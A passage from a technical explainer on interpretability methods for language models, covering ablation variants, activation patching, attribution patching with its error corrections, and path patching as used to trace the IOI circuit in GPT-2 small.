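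Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum by using the constant that does the least damage, which Li and Janson find by gradient descent starting from the mean. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a smaller gap. To see why, let $g(a)$ be the gap when the replacement is the constant $a$. A random replacement gives the average of $g$ over the values drawn, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

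$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} = \min_a g(a) \le E_a[g(a)].$$

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the optimal gap for the median unit (an attention head or a block of neurons) was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess over the optimal gap to spoofing. However, the constant that does the least damage may do so because it best activates a backup. In the example with two units, the optimal constant could be zero, and ablation would then show no effect even though the model normally relies on the first unit.

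Resampling is the stricter test of irrelevance, because a small gap under resampling guarantees a small gap under optimal ablation, but not the other way round. Optimal ablation gives a better estimate of how much the model's performance depends on a unit's information, provided that no other part of the model compensates for the loss.

### How far the results depend on the replacement

Several recent studies repeated their experiments with a second kind of ablation, and their main findings held. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divides GPT-2 small into 24 groups of units and ranks them by their effect on recalling facts. The first block of neurons had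 the largest effect under zero ablation, under mean ablation and when activations were swapped between prompts.

The measured size of an effect can vary with the ablation method. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablating the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that contributed most to language tasks. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 6.2 percentage points under mean ablation, 8.5 under zero ablation and 19.6 when the neurons' activations were replaced with those from a matched prompt. Under all three methods, accuracy on other kinds of task fell by less than one point, so the conclusion that these neurons are specialised did not depend on the method.

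Part of the difference in size arises because resampling moves an activation about $\sqrt2$ times as far as mean ablation does. If two prompts are independent, the expected squared distance between their activations is twice the variance, whereas the expected squared distance from the mean is the variance itself. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, compared the two methods on twelve blocks of an image classifier. The methods ranked the blocks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, but resampling did significantly more damage in seven of them.

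The choice of ablation method can change rankings much more when they cover every unit in a language model. Li and Janson ranked all the heads and blocks of GPT-2 small with each method and compared the results with the ranking from matched-prompt replacement. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. These results are compatible with the more reassuring studies, which mostly covered the strongest units. Those units tend to stand out whatever the replacement, while a modest change in a weaker unit's measured effect can move it far up or down the ranking.

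The same problem affects tests of whole circuits, in which researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour persists. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the published IOI circuit scored lower under resampling than under mean ablation. The number of prompts used to compute the mean also changed the score.

### Removing only the indirect effect

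Ordinary ablation measures a unit's total effect. A researcher who wants only the indirect effect can let the later units respond to the ablation and then put the unit's own write back at the end. Let $c$ be the unit's normal write, $\tilde c$ its replacement, $r$ the final residual stream in a normal run and $\tilde r$ the final stream after the ablation. The streams to normalise and unembed are then

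$$r_{\text{total}} = \tilde r, \qquad r_{\text{direct}} = r - c + \tilde c, \qquad r_{\text{indirect}} = \tilde r - \tilde c + c.$$

In the toy network with output $0.1U + 3V$, where $V$ copies $U$, changing $U$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 3.1 to 0. Restoring only $U$'s direct contribution raises the output to 0.1, so the remaining 3 is $U$'s indirect effect through $V$.

Restoring the write also restores its contribution to the final $\sigma$, so an entropy neuron in the last layer has no indirect effect under this procedure. Counting rescaling as an indirect effect requires freezing the scale as well.

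Gould and colleagues used all three versions on a successor head in Pythia-1.4B. They took 128 passages of ordinary text, found the predictions that got worse when they ablated the head, and calculated how much of the added loss came from predictions that continued a sequence, such as the days of the week. The share was 38.2% under mean ablation and 33% under resampling for the direct effect, 27% and 30% for the total effect, and 6.5% and 5.8% for the indirect effect.

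The researchers conclude that the head's downstream effects matter little for succession. The percentages support a slightly narrower claim, because they measure what each effect consists of and not how large it is. Little of what the head contributes through later units concerns succession, and most of it falls outside the four kinds of behaviour they had identified.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) splits the effect differently, using two kinds of ablation. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In a full ablation, the researcher sets a head's output to zero and recomputes everything. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the researcher first runs the model normally and saves every head's attention pattern, meaning the weights it gives to earlier positions. The researcher then runs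 the model again with the head's output set to zero, but forces all heads to use the saved patterns. Later heads still copy from the same positions, though the content they copy may change.

Olsson and colleagues used the pattern-preserving version in small models. In a model made only of attention heads, fixing the attention patterns makes the rest of the calculation linear apart from normalisation, so the contributions of different heads are nearly additive. But the method can't detect a head that acts by changing the attention patterns of later heads. For example, an induction head depends on an earlier head that records, at each position, which token came before. Pattern-preserving ablation of that earlier head leaves the induction head's attention pattern unchanged, so it misses the contribution that makes induction possible. It would also miss most of what the four indirectly acting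 heads do in the IOI task.

### What a drop shows

If ablating a unit makes a behaviour worse, that is evidence that, on the prompts and measure used, the behaviour depends on the unit having its normal activation rather than the replacement, with the rest of the model intact. The ablation doesn't test whether a model trained without the unit could have learned to do the same task another way.

A drop in performance also does not show that the unit computes anything relevant. Olsson and colleagues note that removing a head can shift the inputs to a later block of neurons, effectively changing their activation thresholds. Neurons that the behaviour needs may then stop working properly, even though the head had no meaningful part in it. *Thinking Sparks!* treats large drops under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. Its choice of zero ablation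 also calls for some caution, because mean ablation often did little to distinguish the groups of heads in preliminary tests. If only zero ablation separates the groups, spoofing or the loss of a constant may account for the difference.

Ablation code must also remove the intended unit. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes an existing program meant to ablate one head by zeroing a slice of its layer's output. The layer's output matrix had already mixed all the heads together, so the program removed a little of every head. Huang compared it with a correct version on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model sees four words and must complete a second copy of them. The effects of the 144 heads under the two versions correlated at only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

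### Why the absence of a drop does not show irrelevance

A behaviour can survive an ablation because another unit takes over, or because many units each contribute a little. Kousar and Zia found that removing one attention block from their smallest model, MambaVision-T, lowered accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average. Removing all six lowered it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate losses. Changing what replaces a unit's output doesn't solve the problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether the size of a head's effect when ablated alone can identify the backup heads in the IOI task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores ranged from 0.603 with zero ablation to 0.753 with mean ablation.

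Ablation can also miss a unit's role when the unit carries information that all the prompts share. Suppose a head detects that the next word should be a name. It does this on every IOI sentence, so its average activation over those sentences, or its activation on any one of them, still indicates a name. Mean ablation and resampling within the dataset preserve that information, so neither changes the behaviour. This shows only that the behaviour doesn't depend on how the head's activation differs among these sentences.

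The chosen measure may not detect an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, so accuracy could miss a loss of confidence, as it does with entropy neurons. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which can still fall in both cases.

### When an effect is negligible

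A small enough experiment will find almost nothing significant, so a nonsignificant result is not evidence that an effect is zero. To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher should choose the largest effect that would be unimportant and show that the plausible values all lie below it. Kousar and Zia do this with an equivalence test, which requires the whole 90% confidence interval to fall within a margin on either side of zero. Suppose a unit's effect on the logit difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 prompts, the interval extends about 0.16 on either side of the measured average, which is too wide to show that the average effect is below 0.1. With 400 prompts, it extends about 0.08, which is narrow enough if the measured average is very close to zero.

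The margin also has to take into account the number of units. If effects were additive, 144 heads contributing 0.025 each would make up GPT-2 small's whole logit difference on the IOI task, though each alone might look negligible.

Testing 144 irrelevant heads at the usual 5% threshold would produce about seven false findings. The Holm procedure guards against this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/144, the next with 0.05/143, and so on until one fails. The stricter thresholds make real effects easier to miss, so failing the corrected test doesn't show that a head is negligible.

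As with entropy neurons, an average change near zero can hide effects of opposite sign on different prompts. Averaging the absolute changes avoids this, but almost any unit has some absolute effect, so the average means little without a comparison to other units.

That is one reason to compare a unit with random units of the same kind. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half, so that luck in the selection couldn't inflate the result. Ablating them one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the chosen five. Huang also checked whether the heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The difference did not clearly exceed that of random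 sets ($p = 0.078$), and a larger repeat gave even weaker evidence ($p = 0.274$).

Without a comparison to ablating random units, a drop in performance can look more informative than it is. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the selected units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, but ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%.

The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If $k$ of $N$ random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(N+1)$, which can't fall below $1/(N+1)$. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses 500 random directions, for a minimum of about 0.002, which is low enough for its eight main tests. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small separately would take nearly 2,900 random draws before any head could pass the Holm correction. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), random sets that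 happened to include a few neurons the model relied on heavily did extreme damage, and the spread kept growing as the researchers drew more sets. Standard deviations are unreliable in that case, and it is safer to count how many random sets do more damage than the chosen one.

Ablating a random unit can still move the residual stream by a different amount than ablating the chosen one. Kousar and Zia controlled for this by keeping the size of each change and shuffling its entries, so that it no longer corresponded to what the block had computed. In MambaVision-T, the shuffled changes did almost the same damage as the real ones. The difference averaged −0.016 percentage points over twelve blocks, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016, which is within their margin of 0.10. Most of the damage in that model came from the size and place of the disturbance. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier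 built only from attention layers and neurons, the average difference was also small, at −0.11 points. But the difference in one layer was 8.75 points, and differences of opposite sign in other layers largely cancelled it in the average.

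## Activation patching: what swapping an activation shows

Activation patching uses a matched pair of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt differs from it in one chosen respect. If copying a unit's activation from one run into the other changes the output, then the activation reflects that difference and the rest of the model responds to it. In a resampling ablation, the replacement comes from a random prompt, which may differ from the original in many ways. Li and Janson objected that resampling makes the model treat the prompt as a different one. Patching does this deliberately, using a prompt the researcher chooses.

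### Three runs and two directions

Activation patching takes three forward passes, or runs of the model from prompt to logits. The researcher runs the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, saving the activations from each. The researcher then reruns one of the prompts, replaces the chosen unit's activation with the one saved from the other prompt, and lets the model recompute everything after it. This is called denoising when a clean activation is put into the corrupted run, and noising when a corrupted activation is put into the clean run.

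Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale the result of denoising by the gap between the two unpatched runs. The same can be done for noising. If $F$ is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference, then

$$\text{denoising effect} = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{corrupted}}}{F_{\text{clean}} - F_{\text{corrupted}}}, \qquad \text{noising effect} = \frac{F_{\text{clean}} - F_{\text{patched}}}{F_{\text{clean}} - F_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

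An effect of 0 means the patch left the output unchanged, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to the other run's value. Wang and colleagues ran a noising experiment on the four indirectly acting heads in the IOI task, which moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. Swapping the two people's roles in the whole prompt should give about −3.55, so the noising effect of those four heads was about 0.95.

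Noising tests whether the clean behaviour needs the unit's clean activation, and denoising tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two logical circuits to show that the two tests can give opposite results. Suppose units $A$ and $B$ are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and the output is 1 or 0.

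| The output is 1 when | Noising $A$ | Denoising $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| either $A$ or $B$ is on | 0 | 1 |
| both $A$ and $B$ are on | 1 | 0 |

If either $A$ or $B$ alone can produce the output, $A$ looks irrelevant when it is turned off in the clean run, because $B$ still produces the output. But $A$ looks decisive when it is turned on in the corrupted run, because the output then appears. If the output needs both units, the results are reversed. The effect in the clean run minus the effect in the corrupted run equals the interaction between $A$ and the rest of the prompt's influence, which is −1 when either unit suffices and +1 when both are needed.

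Trying both directions therefore finds units that one direction would miss, but it can still miss some that matter. Suppose the output needs any two of three units. If all three are on, turning one off leaves two, and if all three are off, turning one on gives only one, so both effects are 0 for every unit.

The second row of the table is common because later units depend on earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising detects both the head and the neuron. Denoising detects only the neuron, because restoring the head's copy of "Nobel" doesn't activate the neuron when the second word is still random, whereas the neuron's own clean activation already includes the result of the earlier steps. Noising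 is therefore often more sensitive than denoising for a unit that acts through later ones.

### How the method developed

The method came to language models from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that defines direct and indirect effects. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used it to study gender bias in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In one example, they measured the probability of "he" divided by that of "she" after the prompt "The nurse said that". The ratio was 0.14 (3.1% to 22.4%), and changing "nurse" to "man" raised it to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passed through one unit, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the unit the activation it has when the word is "man". They called the result an indirect effect, but it is the unit's total effect as defined earlier. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, intervening on ten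 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as large an effect as intervening on all of them.

In 2022 Meng and colleagues instead created the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the largest effect among the middle blocks of neurons was two to five times as large with noise as with swapped words.

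Their IOI results suggest that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. The heads that copy the answer usually give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name, but under noise they give it only 0.26 and give the other name 0.21. Restoring the signal from the four indirectly acting heads recovered the whole logit difference (1.04 on the scale above) when the prompt was corrupted by replacing a name. Under noise it recovered only 0.49, so a researcher who used noise would have underestimated the effect of these heads by about half.

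Heimersheim and Nanda's guide therefore recommends paired prompts, which are still standard. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three runs and two directions. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, applies them to pairs of preferred and rejected answers and uses noising by default.

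### What the corrupted prompt can reveal

Patching, like resampling within one dataset, misses any information the prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find the units that represent the person, but not those that determine that the answer is a country.

The same choice arises in the IOI task. For the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a researcher could use any of these:

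| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer, and whether it comes first or second |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| Alice and Tom … Peter | All the names, and whether any name occurs twice |

Patching with the second prompt would miss a head that signalled only "the answer is the first name", because that is true of both sentences. Patching with the first prompt could reveal it.

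The choice of which names to change affects which heads a search finds. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. When they changed only the second mention of the repeated name, they detected one of the three heads that write the correct name most strongly. When they changed the first two names instead, nearly every version of the method detected all three.

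Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that differ very little for a first search. A small difference makes denoising more sensitive, because less needs restoring, and keeps noising from implicating too many units. To confirm a complete explanation, they recommend prompts that vary everything the explanation mentions. If a unit shows no effect with one corrupted prompt, researchers should test it with other prompts before calling it irrelevant.

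### The choice of metric

The logit difference can show a partial effect from a unit whose patch doesn't change the top prediction, but it can also make damage look like restoration. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names' roles, the logit difference is about 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted one. A patch that damaged the model until it had no preference would bring the difference to 0 and score 0.5, as if it had restored half the behaviour. Looking at each name's logit separately helps guard against this, as does using three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, so that the corrupted run has no preference to destroy.

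Measuring effects by probability can hide units that work against the correct answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the original answer had a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two heads that work against the correct name had an effect of −0.022, just short of the −0.027 needed for detection. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the answer's probability was only 0.0005, and neither head was detected using probability. Both were detected using the logit difference, with either corrupted prompt. Probability also exaggerates effects near the point where the prediction flips. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value.

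The loss is logarithmic, so it has no such floor, but it flattens out once the model is confident. With two candidates, raising the logit difference from 4 to 8 lowers the loss only from 0.018 to 0.0003. The loss also can't distinguish a unit that favours Mary over John from one that favours names in general. This is a drawback when studying the choice between the names, but it helps when looking for units that the logit difference was designed to exclude. Calculating a metric takes almost no compute compared with running the model, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using several and trusting the logit difference most where the results differ.

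### Attribution patching

Patching every unit separately is slow. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes estimating all the effects at once. Let $F(a)$ be the metric when the unit's activation is $a$, and let $a'$ be its activation on the other prompt. Then

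$$\Delta = F(a') - F(a) \;\approx\; \hat\Delta = \nabla F(a)\cdot(a'-a).$$

The gradient $\nabla F(a)$ measures how fast the metric changes as each entry of the activation changes. One backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives the gradient for every unit. The whole scan therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which Nanda estimates is 30,000 times faster than patching the heads of GPT-2 XL one at a time.

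The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate over the whole swap. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that this approximation works well for the outputs of heads and most layers, but poorly for the first block of neurons and for the whole residual stream, where the swap is large. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking the highest-scoring units with real patches. These checks remove false positives but miss false negatives, which are more serious because nobody checks a unit that scored near zero.

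### When the gradient misses a unit

Kramár and colleagues identify two causes of false negatives, one of which is saturated attention. When a head already places nearly all its attention on one position, a small change in its query or key makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero. Swapping the full activation may still redirect its attention completely.

Suppose the attention weight on a word is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is that word's match score with the query minus the alternative's. At $s=8$, the weight is 0.9997 and its slope is 0.0003. If the patch lowers $s$ by 10, the gradient estimate is that the weight will fall by 0.003. It actually falls by 0.88, over 250 times as much. This kind of error matters particularly for a unit that acts by changing which words later heads attend to.

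The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a unit has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is zero. Kramár and colleagues checked three of the worst false negatives of this type among neurons. In two, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, which fits this explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

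Their improved method, AtP\*, has a separate correction for each cause. For queries and keys, it recalculates the attention weights exactly after the swap and uses the gradient only for what follows:

$$\hat\Delta_{QK} = \nabla_p F\cdot(p'-p),$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the head's attention weights before and after. Doing this for all queries and keys costs less than two extra forward passes. To deal with cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by $L-1$. In the example above, if the whole indirect effect passes through one layer of a 12-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5. Every other estimate is zero, so the final score is $5/11$, or about 0.45. The unit now stands out, although the score is a warning sign and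 not a measurement of its effect.

In their tests on attention units in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from recalculating the attention weights.

### Where the remaining error comes from

LayerNorm was another plausible source of error in attribution patching. It rescales the residual stream, so a patch that only lengthens the vector barely changes the input to later units, and the gradient in that direction is close to zero. Baroni and colleagues tested this on their versions of GPT-2 small by patching the residual stream before each layer on 480 IOI prompts. The model without LayerNorm was no better suited to attribution patching than the fine-tuned control that kept it. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Removing LayerNorm had eliminated the error in direct logit attribution, but the error in attribution patching must come mainly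 from other nonlinear steps.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, attribute most of it to the way the later network responds to the patch. Writing $\delta$ for the swap $a'-a$, they expand the true effect one term further:

$$\Delta = \nabla F(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{remainder}.$$

The matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes, taking the whole later network into account. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function is a poor approximation of this. Across three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.04$). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

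The term $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ takes only one more backward pass to compute. When the swap is large, Zhang and Wang divide it into several steps and correct each one. They measured the error on the five units with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
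| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

Five steps nearly eliminated the error in two of these cases. On factual prompts most of the error remained, and in Pythia-410M a single step more than doubled it. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one layer 4 head by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th when its true effect ranked 7th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

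A large correction relative to the original estimate, measured by $|\delta^{\top}H\delta|/(2|\hat\Delta|)$, is also a sign that the estimate may be inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the units, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. However, only 36% of the flagged units had errors that large.

For the saturated head, if the metric is proportional to the attention weight, the warning score is 5, far above the threshold. One corrected step still predicts a fall of only 0.02, because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point, but five steps predict 0.95, close to the true 0.88. AtP\* would get the attention weight exactly right. Zhang and Wang patched heads' outputs, neurons and layers, not queries and keys. They also did not compare their method with AtP\*, so the two corrections are best treated as fixes for different errors.

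Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead use real patches to measure the errors in the estimates. On a single prompt, many errors have the same sign, so they patch a small sample of units and shift the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the highest-scoring units. Over many factual prompts, adding each unit's usual error to its average estimate reduced the error by 75% to 79%. The same approach increased the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the IOI task, probably because the units they chose to measure were unrepresentative.

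Researchers who check units in order of estimated effect may never reach one whose effect the gradient underestimated. Kramár and colleagues therefore propose patching random groups of the low-scoring units and using the results to put a statistical limit on how large any missed effect could be. If researchers already suspect that a particular unit matters, the simplest solution is to run a real patch on it, which takes one run per prompt.

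### A total effect without a route

If a unit has almost no direct effect but a large noising effect, it matters to the difference between the two prompts, and its influence must pass through later units or normalisation. Patching alone does not show which, because it measures only the total effect.

Patching later units as well doesn't show whether an earlier unit affects the output directly or only through them. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two arrangements. In one, unit $A$ affects the output only through unit $B$. In the other, $A$ affects the output directly, while $B$ receives $A$'s signal and strengthens or weakens it. In both, patching either unit changes the output. To distinguish them, a researcher has to change what $A$ sends to the output while $B$ continues to receive $A$'s original signal.

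## Path patching: finding the route an effect takes

Wang and colleagues designed path patching while studying the IOI task, to separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. A researcher chooses a sender, whose activation will change, and one or more receivers, the only places the change may reach. A receiver can be the query, key or value of a later attention head, or the final state of the residual stream.

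### The algorithm

The method takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save every activation.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but give the sender its output from the corrupted run. Hold every other attention head at its clean output so that it can't pass the change on, and let the blocks of neurons and the normalisation steps recompute. Save the new value of each receiver.
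4. Run the clean prompt once more, with the sender back to normal and only the receivers set to their saved values. Recompute everything after them.

The route's effect is the change in logit difference between the first run and the fourth. Wang and colleagues used their ABC sentences as the corrupted prompts and averaged the effect over more than 200 pairs.

Suppose the receiver is a later head's query, and the sender writes $c$ on the clean prompt and $\tilde c$ on the corrupted one. If no block of neurons in between responds to the change, the query saved in step 3 is

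$$q' = \mathrm{LN}(x - c + \tilde c)\,W_Q,$$

where $x$ is the clean stream entering the later head's layer and $W_Q$ is the matrix that the head uses to compute queries. The head's keys and values stay as they were, so the patch can affect the output only by changing which positions the head attends to.

In the toy network with output $0.1U + 3V$, path patching measures $U$'s direct effect when the receiver is the output, and $U$'s indirect effect when the receiver is $V$. It also shows whether unit $A$ acts only through unit $B$ or also affects the output directly, which ordinary patching could not show. With the output as the receiver, the effect is zero in the first case and nonzero in the second.

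### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked back. With the final stream as the receiver, they tried every head as the sender. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. (The numbers give the layer and the head, both counted from zero.)

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 give the correct name 0.59 of their attention on average, and the more they attend to a name, the more strongly they write it. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers took the stream at a name's position after the first block of neurons and multiplied it by the head's combined value and output matrix, then by the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers. Heads 10.7 and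 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the score of the name they attend to.

A name mover would copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so something must make it attend to "Mary". That could be its query, at the end of the sentence, or its key, at the position of "Mary". The researchers judged that the key was unlikely to hold much information about the task, because "Mary" comes early in the sentence. So they patched each earlier head into the name movers' queries, and 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 produced significant drops. These are the four indirectly acting heads, called S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject of the second clause, "John".

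The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", and path patching was used next to trace what information they read from that position. It showed that their values mattered most, and that four earlier heads had a significant effect through those values. Two are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" back to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John". They can do this only because still earlier heads have stored, at the position of "went", the information that the previous token was "John". Patching into the induction heads' keys identified those earlier heads as 2.2 and 4.11.

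| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Act through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token: 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | induction heads' keys |
| Duplicate-token: 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | S-inhibition heads' values |
| Induction: 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | S-inhibition heads' values |
| S-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | name movers' queries |
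| Name movers: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | the logits |

The influence of a previous-token head passes through three other kinds of head before it reaches the output, so no measure of direct effects could have found it. A head can also help by one route and hinder by another. For example, the duplicate-token heads raise the logit difference through the S-inhibition heads' values but lower it through their keys.

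### Evidence beyond the size of the effect

A drop in the logit difference shows that a route matters, but not what it carries. Wang and colleagues also checked the intermediate step, the name movers' attention. When they patched all four S-inhibition heads into the name movers' queries at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", as the explanation predicts.

They then tested which information the heads send. It could be the identity of the repeated name ("avoid John") or the position where it first occurred ("avoid the second name"). To separate the two, they built sentences that changed one or both, and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences into the original. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones removes the useful identity signal but keeps the position. Swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but keeps "John"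 as the repeated name. The logit differences were:

| Identity signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These results fit a simple sum,

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three identity signals. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity, and reversing it alone is enough to make the model prefer the wrong name.

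The position signal should come from the duplicate-token and induction heads, since they find the first "John". Patching their outputs from sentences with a different position signal caused at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8%. The position also seems to be relative. Adding text before the sentence, which moves both mentions of "John" equally, left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57, compared with 3.56).

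Together, these results make a strong case that the S-inhibition heads matter, although they contribute little to the output directly. The logit difference reversed sign, by an amount that depended on which signal the researchers changed, whereas general damage to the model would have pushed it towards zero. Such damage would also be unlikely to move the name movers' attention to the one position the explanation predicts.

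The researchers also tested the explanation on new sentences. If the model relies on detecting repetition, mentioning Mary a second time should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding an extra mention of John instead lowered the share to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

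Wang and colleagues did not check the weights to confirm that the duplicate-token heads detect repetition. They also did not work out how an induction head, which normally copies the next token, comes to signal a position.

### Testing a whole set of paths

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) generalised the method to test whether a set of paths accounts for a behaviour, not just whether a path has an effect. The researcher hypothesises which paths from input to output matter, then gives every other path a different input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

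To give different paths different inputs, the researchers write the network out so that each path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, which each add their output to the stream. Its output is $f_1(f_0(x)+x) + f_0(x) + x$. The expanded version has four inputs:

$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3)+x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

To test whether $f_1$ ignores what $f_0$ writes, one changes only $x_3$. Pearl's theory calls the result a path-specific effect.

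Let $G(x_r)$ be the normal output on a reference input $x_r$, and $G_H(x_r,x_c)$ the output when the supposedly unimportant paths receive another input, $x_c$. With $\delta$ as a measure of the difference between two outputs, the score is

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{E[\delta(G(x_r),\,G_H(x_r,x_c))]}{E[\delta(G(x_r),\,G(x_c))]}.$$

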